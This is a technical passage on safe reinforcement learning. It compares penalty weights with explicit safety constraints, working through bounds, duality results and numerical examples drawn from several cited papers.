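The remaining tests used a simulated lunar lander, which had to keep its speed below 0.9 throughout the landing, and two navigation tasks from OpenAI's Safety Gym. The table gives the results for the improved estimate.

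| Training method | Lander: safety | PointGoal1: return, safety | CarGoal1: return, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety term | 84.3% | 14.79, 80.6% | 17.65, 79.9% |
| Per-step limit | 89.0% | 5.63, 89.4% | 7.85, 89.4% |
| Whole-run limit | 95.3% | 6.76, 94.3% | 14.62, 99.1% |

The lander's target was 95%, and only the whole-run method with the improved estimate reached it. With the original estimate, the lander reached 93.3%. The lander figures are averages over ten training runs, each tested on 200 landings. In the Safety Gym comparison, the whole-run agent used a different training algorithm from the other two, which may explain some of the difference.

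Longer tasks gave worse results. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report that noise in the whole-run gradient hinders learning over long horizons, and they propose a compromise. Their agent earns its safety reward at a step only if it has been safe throughout a short window ending there. A window of one step gives the per-step count, and a window as long as the episode gives the whole-run probability. They prove that, with a suitable threshold, a limit on any window length guarantees (1 − δ)-safety. They tested a window of six steps on six simulated tasks with a horizon of 200 steps and a target of 0.95:

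| Task | Per-step: return, safety | Six-step window: return, safety | Whole run: return, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 373.84, 0.60 | 379.93, 0.87 | 3.14, 0.61 |
| BallCircle | 103.30, 0.63 | 142.89, 0.84 | 18.05, 0.81 |
| BallReach | 0.93, 0.66 | 1.48, 0.80 | −0.66, 0.76 |
| CarRun | 240.69, 0.56 | 230.29, 0.88 | 71.16, 0.87 |
| CarCircle | 54.94, 0.75 | 63.69, 0.82 | 26.88, 0.96 |
| CarReach | 1.18, 0.89 | 1.69, 0.88 | 0.01, 0.97 |

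Only two of the 18 results reach the target. Both come from the whole-run method, and in CarReach the agent earned almost nothing. In BallRun, the agent trained with the same method lost nearly all of the 1,335.50 points that an agent without a safety term earned, and was still safe in only 61% of episodes. The six-step window usually offered the best compromise between return and safety. Chen and Paternain's figures show that it had a lower return than the per-step method in CarRun and slightly lower safety in CarReach, although they write that it beat that method on both measures in every task.

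The theorems don't contradict these results. They apply to policies that satisfy the stated condition, and an algorithm can finish training without finding one.

### The same average with a different worst case

The failure probability ignores how severe a failure is, so a designer who cares about severity needs to look at the worst episodes. One common measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average cost over the worst share of episodes. For a cost X, such as the number of unsafe steps, the formula is

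CVaR_α(X) = the smallest value, over all ν, of ν + E[max(X − ν, 0)] / (1 − α)

With α = 0.95, this measure averages over the worst 5% of trips. For the stalling robot, these are the 1% of trips with 10 unsafe steps and another 4% with none, so the average is 2. For the corner-cutting robot, every trip in the worst 5% has one unsafe step, so the average is 1. The corner-cutting robot therefore looks better by this measure, although ten times as many of its trips include an unsafe step and its overall average is the same. Over only the worst 1% of trips, the averages are 10 for the stalling robot and 1 for the corner-cutting robot.

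Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, go further and require a limit to hold in every episode, apart from events of probability zero. They argue that a 0.99 probability of landing a plane safely may not be good enough, and that a car that keeps to its lane only on average could cause a catastrophe. Their limit is a safety budget, the maximum total cost allowed in an episode. With a budget of five unsafe steps per trip, both delivery robots easily comply on average, since each averages 0.1. If the budget must hold on every trip, the corner-cutting robot still complies, but the stalling robot exceeds it on 1% of its trips. A budget of zero would require every run to be fully safe, and both robots would fail.

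Sootla and colleagues enforce the budget by adding the remaining budget to the agent's state. An ordinary policy chooses its action from the current situation alone, so a robot that has already spent four steps in the lane behaves like one that has spent none. With the remaining budget in its state, the robot can learn to be more careful as the budget runs out. They report that a policy trained with one budget can generalise to others, and that starting training episodes with random budgets produces a single policy for a range of limits.

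Discounting weakens this limit too. When later costs count for less, the remaining budget follows the rule

new budget = (old budget − cost of this step) / γ

so a budget that the agent doesn't touch grows over time. At γ = 0.95, an unused budget of 5 is worth about 65 after 50 steps, and the robot could then incur a cost of 65 in a single step without breaking the limit.

Once the budget falls below zero, the method replaces the normal task cost with an infinite one. Training algorithms can't work with infinite values, so Sootla and colleagues use a large finite cost n instead, which applies at every step from then on. They prove that the best attainable value approaches that of the infinite-cost problem as n grows. But for any particular n, the agent solves the original problem only approximately, and the designer again has to choose the size of a penalty.

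## Is there a weight large enough to guarantee safety, and what does it cost?

A larger weight never makes the best policy less safe, so a designer who can't work out the right weight could choose a huge one. If at least one available policy is completely safe, a short calculation gives a weight that keeps the failure probability under any chosen limit. However, that weight is often far larger than necessary, and an oversized penalty causes other problems.

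### A bound on the failure probability

Suppose the agent pays the penalty at most once per episode, with no discounting, and one policy never fails and earns an expected return of R_safe. That policy pays no penalty, so its score is R_safe at every weight. The best policy at weight w, with return R_w and failure probability p_w, must score at least as much:

R_w − w × p_w ≥ R_safe

R_w can't exceed R_max, the highest return that any policy earns before penalties. Rearranging gives

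p_w ≤ (R_max − R_safe) / w

In the five-route example, the fastest route earns 10 points and the crash-free route earns 4, so the crash probability is at most 6/w. To guarantee a crash probability of 1% or less, the designer needs w = 600.

| Weight | Guaranteed maximum (6/w) | Actual failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 4% |
| 60 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0% |

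Any weight above 57.1 already brings the crash rate down to 0.5%, so the weight required for the guarantee is more than ten times what is necessary. The bound is loose because it is calculated from only two returns and leaves out the routes in between. The excess weight also reduces the reward. Just above 600, the robot switches from route 4, which earns 7 points and meets the 1% limit, to route 5, which earns 4.

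The designer can guarantee a level of safety without knowing the trade-off curve. It is enough to know that no trip can earn more than 10 points, and that a robot left in the depot earns 0 and never crashes. The probability of a crash is then at most 10/w, where w is the penalty weight, so a weight of 1,000 keeps it at 1% or less.

If the agent is penalized for every unsafe step, the same argument bounds the expected number of unsafe steps. The failure probability is at most that number, so the bound applies to it too. As the weight grows, the failure probability may sometimes rise, as it did for the stalling robot, but its upper bound keeps falling.

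If no policy is completely safe, the ceiling can't fall to zero. When the safest policy fails with probability p₀ and earns R₀, the bound becomes

p_w ≤ p₀ + (R_max − R₀) / w

If the city closes route 5 and every order must go out, route 4 is the safest option left. The bound is then 0.5% + 3/w, which stays above 0.5% however large the weight w is.

This assumes that training finds the best policy. If the trained policy scores ε points less than the best one, its failure probability can be up to ε/w higher. At w = 600, a robot that falls 6 points short may crash on up to 2% of trips instead of 1%. A high weight also makes it easier to fall that far short, because each extra percentage point of crash risk lowers the score by 6 points.

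### Ruling out failure completely

The bound shrinks as the weight grows but never reaches zero. A finite weight can still rule out failure if there is a gap between zero and the smallest nonzero failure probability. Route 5 never crashes, and the next safest route crashes on 0.5% of trips. When w is above 1,200, the bound 6/w is below 0.5%, so only route 5 satisfies it. In the sweep, a weight of 600 was already enough.

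The gap is much wider in a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. From a given starting state, a policy that doesn't choose at random has a failure probability of either 0 or 1, so without discounting a penalty slightly larger than R_max − R_safe would be enough. With discounting, the penalty must be larger, because it counts for less the later it comes.

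Garrett Thomas, Yuping Luo and Tengyu Ma calculate how much larger in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, where the agent keeps receiving −C once it is in an unsafe state. They call a state irrecoverable if it isn't unsafe yet but every possible sequence of actions leads to an unsafe one. A car that is too close to a pedestrian to stop is in an irrecoverable state. Their lemma makes three assumptions:

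- The environment is deterministic.
- Task rewards lie between r_min and r_max.
- From any irrecoverable state, the agent reaches an unsafe state within H* steps, whatever it does.

If these hold, the optimal policy never chooses an action that leads from a safe state to an unsafe or irrecoverable one, provided that

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max

The proof compares the best that can follow a dangerous action with the worst that can follow a safe one. At best, the agent receives r_max for H* steps after a dangerous action and −C from then on, a discounted total of

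[r_max × (1 − γ^H*) − C × γ^H*] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever and earn at least r_min/(1 − γ). The formula comes from requiring the first total to be smaller than the second and solving for C.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the results are:

| H* | C must exceed | Total discounted penalty, C/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
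| 500 | 151 | 15,120 |

The highest possible discounted return in this environment is 100. A small penalty is enough when H* = 10, but when H* = 500 the total penalty must be about 150 times that return. The discount factor matters as much as the horizon. At H* = 100, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 raises the required C from 1.73 to about 168.

### Why designers rarely know H*

H* is the longest possible delay between a failure becoming unavoidable and the failure happening. If the car needs three seconds to stop and makes ten decisions per second, H* is about 30 steps, and doubling the decision rate doubles it. But a delivery robot without enough charge to reach a charger may drive for hundreds of steps before its battery runs out in a cycle lane.

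A designer can usually list the unsafe states, but finding the irrecoverable states requires knowing how the environment responds to every action. H* has to cover the irrecoverable state that takes the longest to lead to an unsafe one. If the designer underestimates H*, the guarantee no longer holds. With the rewards in the table, a designer who assumes H* = 10 when the true value is 100 can set C sixteen times too low.

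Thomas, Luo and Ma treat H* as unknown in their experiments. Their agent learns a model of the environment and uses it to simulate H steps, a number the researchers choose. H should ideally exceed H*, but prediction errors accumulate over longer simulations. The researchers tried 5 and 10 steps and settled on 10. The algorithm calculates C from the formula, using the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. On four simulated walking and running tasks, where a violation meant falling over or touching the ground with the head, the agents matched or exceeded the returns of several model-free safety methods with far fewer violations.

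The guarantee doesn't fully cover the tested algorithm. The theorem for learned models requires the model to predict a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and the agent must plan for the worst state in that set. In unfamiliar situations, the set may be so large that no action looks good enough for the theorem to apply. The tested algorithm averages over the predictions instead, because planning for the worst state gave poorer results, probably by making the agent too cautious to explore.

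Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, derive a penalty that doesn't require H*. Their agent decides when a vehicle, such as an aircraft, should use an experimental controller and when it should switch to a trusted backup. For a deterministic system with n states and no negative task rewards, they prove that the following penalty for each unsafe step is enough if a safe policy exists:

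penalty = r_max / (γⁿ × (1 − γ))

A fixed policy that hasn't failed after n steps must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat the same loop forever. It therefore either fails within n steps or never fails, and the penalty is large enough to outweigh all the reward the agent could collect.

Vehicles don't have a small, countable set of states, so Miller and colleagues replaced n with the maximum number of steps in an episode, which was 400 in most of their scenarios. With their discount factor of 0.995 and a reward of up to 1 per step, the penalty comes to about 1,485. The trained agents stayed safe in all the reported tests, even from starting conditions outside their training. Selection also contributed to this result, because the researchers tested each agent after every round of training and chose the best performer among the safe versions. In one scenario, they also needed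 a neural network with twice as many units per layer to get a safe policy. In two others, a conventional method used the experimental controller more than their agent did, and they concluded that the agent was safe but not optimal.

### Penalising failure early

Massiani and colleagues prove a similar result for deterministic systems, in discrete or continuous time, where the agent receives the penalty once, at the moment of failure. They call the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever the viability kernel, and assume that an agent that leaves it fails within some maximum time T_f. Under this assumption, if the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, every optimal policy is safe and achieves the highest return any safe policy can.

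The threshold in their formula grows in proportion to e^(T_f/τ), where τ measures how far ahead the agent looks: a reward at time t counts for e^(−t/τ) of its face value. They illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and earns 1 point per unit of time while it is falling off the near edge. The reward therefore encourages the robot to jump, and only the penalty for hitting the ground discourages it. With τ = 1 and a shelf that takes five units of time to cross, their formula gives:

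| Duration of the fall | Smallest penalty that keeps the robot on the shelf |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 295 |
| 10 | about 43,900 |

A penalty of 1 would be enough if the designer applied it and ended the episode at the edge of the shelf instead of at the ground. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earlier of two linked states when failure is already certain in both.

The threshold also depends on the task reward. In a simulated satellite task, failure means crashing or drifting out of radio range. When the satellite earns 1 point for being exactly at its target and nothing elsewhere, any positive penalty makes the optimal policy safe. When it earns 1 point for being near the target at any speed, the penalty has to reach 111, because a satellite moving too fast to recover can still collect reward on its way to failure. A different reward, which penalises high speed and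 thruster use, requires a penalty of 136 because it lowers the value of states from which the satellite could survive. Both figures use a discount factor of 0.6, so rewards in the distant future have little effect on the satellite's decisions.

The assumption of a maximum time to failure doesn't always hold. In an idealised model, a pencil takes longer to fall the closer it starts to perfect balance, with no upper limit. Massiani and colleagues argue that this is often a flaw in the model rather than a property of the real system. More seriously, their proof treats the values of safe and doomed states as independent, but a neural network that adjusts one may change the other. They leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case.

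### What randomness does to the guarantee

In a random environment, a dangerous action may turn out well, so the agent receives the penalty only some of the time. Miller and colleagues compensate by dividing their penalty by the probability of the least likely path of n steps. If the least likely outcome of any step has a probability of 50%, a path of 100 steps can have a probability as low as 0.5¹⁰⁰, so the penalty must be about 10³⁰ times larger, which is far too large to use in training.

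Thomas, Luo and Ma outline an extension to random environments for a designer who accepts a failure probability of δ. It gives a sufficient C only if

q × γᴴ > δ

Here q is the smallest chance that an unacceptable action leads to failure within H steps. With δ = 1%, γ = 0.99 and H = 100, q must be greater than 2.7%. The result therefore requires every action's risk of failure to be either below 1% or above 2.7%. According to the paper, q can never exceed δ, but if that were true, no C would meet the condition.

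The agent's own randomness causes a different problem. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, study training methods that reward an agent for keeping its choices varied. Soft actor-critic, the widely used algorithm on which Thomas, Luo and Ma built theirs, is one such method. The temperature, α, sets the size of the reward for variety. The optimal policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(value/α), so every action, however bad, has some chance of being chosen, and no finite penalty can make the policy completely safe.

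Suppose an agent must choose between a safe action and an unsafe one whose value is 10 points lower. The probability of the unsafe action is 1/(1 + e^(10/α)):

| Temperature α | Probability of the unsafe action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0045% |
| 2 | 0.67% |
| 5 | 11.9% |

Even at a temperature of 1, an agent that faces this choice 1,000 times has a 4.4% chance of taking the unsafe action at least once. If the temperature doubles, the difference in value must also double to keep that probability the same, which requires a larger penalty.

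A practical remedy is to train with randomness and then deploy an agent that always takes its most probable action, which is always safe above a finite penalty. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues tested such agents on a simulated pendulum with a penalty of 90 and a hopping robot with a penalty of 500. Agents trained with more randomness (a higher temperature) withstood stronger disturbances, because they had learned to keep away from states with few safe actions. They also collected less reward, and some of the hopping robots learned to stand still.

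### The Minmax penalty

*ROSARL* approaches random environments differently. It doesn't require that any policy be completely safe. It calls a policy safe if no other policy has a lower failure probability from any state, and looks for a penalty that makes the optimal policy safe in this sense. The result, the Minmax penalty, applies to tasks without discounting in which each episode ends at either a goal or an unsafe state. Its size is

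(r_max − r_min) × D / K

or the size of the lowest task reward if that is a harsher penalty. D is the diameter of the environment, the largest expected number of steps that any policy can take to end an episode. K is its controllability, which measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. To find K, take any two policies and the state where their chances of a safe ending differ most. K is the smallest such difference among all pairs of policies.

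The formula resembles the earlier calculation for the five routes. The range of rewards times the diameter gives a rough limit on how much the returns of two policies can differ, and controllability is the smallest difference in their safety. For the routes, those numbers are 6 points and 0.5 percentage points, and dividing the first by the second again gives 1,200.

Under the definition of controllability, including two policies that are equally safe everywhere would make the penalty infinite, because the difference between them is zero. The paper's own example avoids this by counting only policies that differ in a relevant way. The paper also claims that any penalty below the value given by its formula makes the optimal policy unsafe, but in the same example a slightly smaller penalty still produces safe policies.

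Calculating D and K directly would require examining every policy, so the agent estimates the penalty during training. The penalty is the difference between the highest and lowest values the agent has predicted for any state so far, where a value is the expected future return. If the values range from −3 to 7, the agent loses 10 points the next time it fails. That loss lowers its predictions near the danger, perhaps to −10, which raises the next penalty to 17. This procedure leaves out controllability, but repeated accidents increase the penalty in environments where accidents are hard to avoid.

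The researchers first tested the estimated penalty in a small grid world with a pool of lava. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 points per step, and on 25% of steps a random action replaced its own. They compared the estimated penalty with fixed penalties from 0 to 5 over 10,000 episodes, averaging 70 runs. Small fixed penalties left the agent unsafe and large ones slowed its learning, while the estimated penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. When they raised the share of random actions from 0 to 50%, the agent learned a larger penalty and took longer, safer routes, but its failure rate still rose because it started next to the lava.

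They also tested a harder version of one of OpenAI's Safety Gym tasks, in which any collision ended the episode. An ordinary agent received a fixed −1 for a collision, and two other agents trained with a limit of zero on unsafe behaviour. Over ten runs, the failure rates of all three stayed relatively high. The agent with the estimated penalty failed far less often, but it earned less reward.

The Minmax penalty doesn't let a designer choose a failure probability. In the five-route city, it sends the robot down route 5 even if the designer would accept crashes on 1% of trips. If the safest possible policy fails 10% of the time, the Minmax penalty can't reduce the failure rate below 10%. *ROSARL* suggests that future versions could scale the penalty down for less serious harm, such as breaking a vase. The designer would then have to choose the scaling factor, which is itself a weight.

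### When the best policy gives up the task

In a deterministic environment with a safe way to do the job, raising the weight further above the threshold doesn't change the optimal policy. But real robots usually can't reduce their risk to zero while moving, so a large enough weight makes doing nothing score best.

Suppose the city closes route 5 and the robot may stay in the depot, where it scores 0. Route 4 scores 7 − 0.005w, which is negative once w exceeds 1,400, so above that weight the robot never leaves the depot. In general, this limit is the return divided by the failure probability, so a robot that crashes once in 100,000 trips and earns 7 points per trip keeps working up to w = 700,000. A designer who doesn't know the failure probability can't tell how close a weight is to the limit. A language model can likewise avoid every harmful answer by refusing to answer anything.

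In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey illustrate the same problem with a robot so cautious near a pond that it never reaches its goal on the far side.

One way to avoid this is to penalise only the part of the failure probability that exceeds the limit. For a limit of 1%, the robot's score would be

expected reward − η × (failure probability − 1%), with no deduction at or below 1%

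Routes 4 and 5 are within the limit, so they keep their full scores of 7 and 4. Route 2 exceeds the limit by three percentage points and scores 9 − 0.03η, which is less than 7 once η is above 66.7. Routes 1 and 3 drop below 7 at smaller values of η. The robot therefore takes route 4 for every η above 66.7.

However, the training algorithm now has to estimate the failure probability during training, because an individual crash no longer carries a fixed deduction. The designer also needs a large enough η. For their version of such a penalty, Hazra and colleagues give the largest multiplier of the constrained problem as a sufficient size, but this multiplier isn't known in advance. They also think a penalty that starts abruptly at the limit makes training unstable, and blame this for the poor returns of two earlier methods. Their version adds a small, capped bonus for staying below the limit.

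### Rare failures and noisy training

Even when the optimal policy under a huge weight is the right one, training may not find it. Suppose a robot crashes once in 10,000 trips and the penalty is 10,000 points, so the expected penalty is 1 point per trip. The training algorithm updates the policy after each batch of 1,000 trips. The chance that a batch contains no crash, and therefore no penalty, is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%.

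| Crashes in the batch | Share of batches | Average penalty per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 0 |
| 1 | 9.0% | 10 |
| 2 or more | 0.5% | 20 or more |

No batch gives an average close to the true value of 1. In most batches, the penalty has no effect, and the update reinforces whatever earned the most task reward, including driving faster through busy streets. When a crash occurs, the update makes every action on that trip less likely, even harmless actions.

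The penalty can also add so much noise that it hides the task reward. The average penalty per batch has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. If the task reward has a standard deviation of about 2 points per trip, its batch average has a standard deviation of only 0.06 points, a fiftieth as much. Doubling the weight doubles the noise from the penalty without making crashes any more frequent in the data. Estimating the crash rate to within about 10% would take around a million trips, whatever the weight.

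Large penalties also make it harder for a neural network to predict values. In the earlier example with H* = 500, unsafe states have a value of about −15,100, while safe states have values between 0 and 100. A 1% error on an unsafe state is 151 points, more than the whole range for safe states. Networks usually learn by reducing squared errors, so these few states can dominate training. Massiani and colleagues warn that arbitrarily large penalties can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best, but add that it is often impossible to calculate. In experiments by Thomas, Luo and Ma, a larger C reduced violations but slowed the growth of rewards.

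### Forgetting what is dangerous

An agent that has learned to avoid a danger stops collecting data about it. Many algorithms train on a store of recent experience and discard the oldest steps as new ones arrive. Suppose the store holds a million steps and each trip takes 100 steps, so it covers the last 10,000 trips. If the robot crashes on average once in 10,000 trips, there is a 37% chance that the store contains no crashes.

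Nothing in the data then keeps the predicted value of the dangerous states low. As the network keeps learning from similar but safe situations, its predictions for the dangerous ones may drift upwards until the robot tries them again and crashes. A larger penalty lowers the original prediction but can't replace the missing data. Forgetting can happen this way, but this reasoning doesn't establish how often it does.

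*ROSARL* describes intrinsic fear, a method Lipton and colleagues proposed in 2016 that could counter this. The agent trains a separate model to predict the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. It multiplies that probability by a "fear factor" and subtracts the result from the values it is learning. The agent can therefore receive a penalty for approaching danger even when its recent experience contains no crash, but the designer has to choose the fear factor.

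## Are there safety levels that no weight can produce?

No weight makes the delivery robot take route 3, which earns 7.5 points and crashes on 2% of trips, even though it is the best single route for a designer who accepts crashes on at most 2% of trips. The robot prefers route 3 to route 2 only if the weight is above (9 − 7.5) / (0.04 − 0.02) = 75, and prefers it to route 4 only if the weight is below (7.5 − 7) / (0.02 − 0.005) ≈ 33.3. No weight meets both conditions.

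On a graph of reward against failure probability, route 3 lies below the straight line that joins routes 2 and 4. At a failure probability of 2%, the reward on that line is 7.86 points. A route that lies below the line between two others scores lower than at least one of them, whatever the weight.

### Mixing two routes

The robot can reach the points on that line if it may choose at random. Suppose that before each trip it takes route 2 with probability q and route 4 otherwise. Then

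expected reward = 7 + 2q

failure probability = 0.5% + 3.5% × q

Setting the failure probability to 2% gives q = 1.5/3.5, or about 43%, and a reward of about 7.86. This mixed policy crashes exactly as often as route 3 and earns 0.36 points more. Mixing also helps at other limits:

| Limit on crashes | Best single route | Best mixed policy | Weight at which the mix is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | route 5, earns 4 | 50% route 4, 50% route 5, earns 5.5 | 600 |
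| 1% | route 4, earns 7 | 14% route 2, 86% route 4, earns 7.29 | 57.1 |
| 2% | route 3, earns 7.5 | 43% route 2, 57% route 4, earns 7.86 | 57.1 |
| 3% | route 3, earns 7.5 | 71% route 2, 29% route 4, earns 8.43 | 57.1 |
| 6% | route 2, earns 9 | 33% route 1, 67% route 2, earns 9.33 | 16.7 |

Three different limits share the weight 57.1. The reason is visible in the score of a mix of routes 2 and 4:

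score = 7 − 0.005w + q × (2 − 0.035w)

If w is below 57.1, the last bracket is positive and the robot does best with q = 1, which is route 2 on every trip. If w is above 57.1, it does best with q = 0. At exactly 57.1, the bracket is zero and every value of q scores 6.71. The reward then doesn't favour 43% over any other value, so the robot's crash rate could end up anywhere between 0.5% and 4%.

A designer may have good reasons not to want a mix. The 2% is an average over trips, and on the 43% of trips that go by route 2, the risk is 4%. If the company has promised every customer a risk of at most 2%, only routes 3, 4 and 5 qualify, and the right answer is the route that no weight can produce. Csaba Szepesvári (2020), in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, notes that it is often hard to persuade people to accept random choices, because they raise questions of accountability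 and explainability, and he gives autonomous driving as an example. But ruling out randomness makes the problem harder to solve. He cites a result by Eugene Feinberg to show that even checking whether some non-random policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large problem.

If the robot must pick a single route, the penalty on excess failure probability from the previous section can make it choose route 3. With a limit of 2%, routes 3, 4 and 5 incur no penalty, and route 2 scores 9 − 0.02η, which falls below route 3's score of 7.5 once η exceeds 75. This works because the penalty is no longer proportional to the crash rate.

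### The same failure with a continuous choice

The gap at route 3 doesn't come from having only five routes. Ramirez and colleagues give an example with a continuous range of options, which they adapted from Degrave and Korshunova:

minimise cos x, subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2

One can think of x as a speed setting, cos x as the cost of being slow, and sin x as the amount of unsafe behaviour. The limit on unsafe behaviour, ε, is between 0 and 1. As x rises, the cost falls and unsafe behaviour increases, so the best setting is the highest one within the limit, x = arcsin ε. For ε = 0.5, x is π/6, or about 0.52, and the cost is about 0.87.

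A designer who uses a penalty coefficient c instead minimises

cos x + c × sin x

The second derivative of this function is −cos x − c × sin x. For every c of zero or more, it is negative at every x from 0 up to π/2. The curve therefore bends downwards along its whole length, and the lowest point of such a curve is always at an end of the interval. The value is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2, so only three outcomes are possible:

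| Coefficient | Setting with the lowest total | Unsafe behaviour, sin x |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | π/2 | 1, the maximum |
| exactly 1 | 0 and π/2 tie | 0 or 1 |
| above 1 | 0 | 0 |

No coefficient returns arcsin ε, whichever limit the designer has in mind. The penalised problem gives either full speed or a standstill.

The constrained problem does have a multiplier, ε/√(1 − ε²), which is about 0.58 when ε = 0.5. Using it as the penalty coefficient doesn't help. It makes the slope of the penalised curve zero at x = π/6, as a multiplier should, but the curve bends downwards, so this point is its maximum. The total is 1.15 there, at the setting the designer wants, and 0.58 at full speed, so a training algorithm that reduces the total moves away from the desired setting.

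Ramirez and colleagues also prove that the correct multiplier does make the constrained solution a minimiser of the weighted sum if the objective and the constraint are both convex, meaning that their curves bend upwards or are straight. Deep learning problems are rarely convex. More generally, a weighted sum can reach only the points of the trade-off curve that lie on its convex envelope, the boundary made by stretching straight lines across any dents. To check for a dent at the limit, the designer would need to know the curve there, which means solving the constrained problem first.

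A sweep that misses its target therefore doesn't prove that no coefficient can reach it. In another of their tests, a small classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. They tried 20 coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude. A coefficient of 1 gave 54%, and the next one, 2.15, gave 75%. A finer sweep might find a coefficient in between that hits 70%, as they acknowledge, but no sweep can hit the target in the cosine example.

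### Why weights and limits still trace the same curve

All this seems to contradict the finding of Paternain and colleagues that weights and limits trace the same trade-off curve. That finding rests on a theorem about the duality gap, which measures how much is lost by replacing a limit with the best possible multiplier. For a limit of 2%, define

d(λ) = the highest value, over all policies, of: expected reward + λ × (2% − failure probability)

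A policy that respects the limit gets a bonus or nothing from the second term, never a deduction. The value d(λ) is therefore at least as high as the best reward any permitted policy can earn, so each λ gives a ceiling on the answer to the constrained problem. For the five routes, the ceilings are:

| λ | Route that attains the highest value | Ceiling d(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 8.60 |
| 50 | 2 | 8.00 |
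| 57.1 | 2 and 4 | 7.86 |
| 60 | 4 | 7.90 |
| 100 | 4 | 8.50 |

The duality gap is the difference between the lowest ceiling, 7.86, and the best reward within the limit. If the robot must choose a single route, the best reward is 7.5 and the gap is 0.36. If it can mix routes, the best reward is 7.86 and the gap is zero.

Theorem 3 of Paternain and colleagues shows that the gap is zero in general for limits on discounted time in the safe sets, provided the agent may use any policy, including random ones. Task rewards must also be bounded, and Slater's condition must hold, which means that at least one policy must do strictly better than every limit requires. Route 4 satisfies this condition for a limit of 2%, because it crashes on only 0.5% of trips. No policy can satisfy it for a limit of 0%, because a crash rate can't be below 0%. Without Slater's condition, there may be no finite multiplier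 that fits the limit. On the smooth trade-off curve 20√p, for example, a weight of w produces a failure probability of (10/w)², which is above zero for every finite w.

The proof shows that the trade-off curve is concave when the agent may use any policy. It starts with the best policies for two different limits. Each policy has an occupation measure, the discounted share of time it spends in every combination of state and action. The expected return and the time spent in a safe set are both weighted sums of these shares. The set of possible occupation measures is convex, so for any average of the two measures there is a policy that produces it. That policy has the averaged return and the averaged safety, so the trade-off curve never falls below the straight line between two of its points. Such a curve has a straight line touching it from above at each point, and the slope of that line is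 the multiplier.

Szepesvári gives the recipe for the averaged policy. In each state, it takes an action with probability

(share of time in this state taking this action) / (share of time in this state)

The agent can thus make its random choices during the episode instead of tossing a coin at the start. He cites Eitan Altman's textbook on the subject for the result that a problem with n limits and finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states. For the robot with one limit on crashes, that could be a single junction where routes 2 and 4 divide. A coin toss before the episode averages both the time in each state and the chance of a fully safe run over the two routes. The recipe preserves the average time in each state, but not necessarily the chance of a fully safe run.

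The same freedom to randomise explains the cosine example. Ramirez and colleagues choose a single value of x, just as a designer chooses a single set of parameters for a neural network. If a lottery were allowed, the designer could pick π/2 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. The expected unsafe behaviour would then be ε and the expected cost 1 − ε, which for ε = 0.5 is 0.5 instead of 0.87. This lottery is optimal at c = 1, where every other lottery between 0 and π/2 has the same total. So the two results agree, and the cosine example behaves just like the routes.

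Real agents don't have access to every conceivable policy, since a neural network can represent only some of them. Theorem 4 covers this case. Suppose that for any policy, some setting of the network's parameters gives action probabilities that differ from it by no more than κ in total in any state. The lowest ceiling for the network then lies between the best return over all policies and that return minus

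(B + Λ) × κ / (1 − γ)

B is the largest possible task reward in one step, and Λ is the sum of the multipliers for slightly stricter limits. With B = 1, Λ = 9, γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.001, the difference is at most 1 point on a task where the highest possible return is 100. A more flexible network has a smaller κ and a smaller difference, but it must also be able to imitate policies that choose actions at random. If the designer trains such a policy but deploys an agent that always takes the most probable action, the agent no longer produces the mix.

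### Why the right weight can return the wrong policy

When the gap is zero, the best multiplier can be used to calculate the highest reward attainable within the limit, but an agent trained with that multiplier may still break the limit. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that every solution of the constrained problem also maximises the weighted reward at the best multiplier. However, other policies may reach the same maximum while breaking the limit.

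Their example is a robot that monitors two regions, R₁ and R₂, from a base R₀. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. The designer gives it 1 point for every step at the base, λ₁ for every step in R₁ and λ₂ for every step in R₂.

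| Weights | What the robot does | Time in R₀, R₁, R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| both below 1 | returns to the base at every opportunity | half at the base, half divided between the regions |
| λ₁ above 1 and larger than λ₂ | stays in R₁ | 0, 100%, 0 |
| λ₂ above 1 and larger than λ₁ | stays in R₂ | 0, 0, 100% |
| both exactly 1 | anything, since every step earns 1 point | any possible division |

In the first row, the two regions together get only half the time, so they can't each get a third. The correct policy chooses each of the two available moves with probability 1/2, which gives each place a third of the time. This policy is optimal only in the last row, where every other policy is too. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues call this a tautology, since the reward gives no information about how to find the right policy.

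They expect such ties to be widespread, and their argument is convincing. A standard result for ordinary reinforcement learning is that any fixed reward has an optimal policy without randomness. Constrained problems often require randomness, and when they do, the best multiplier has at least two optimal policies, the random one that solves the constrained problem and a non-random one that may not.

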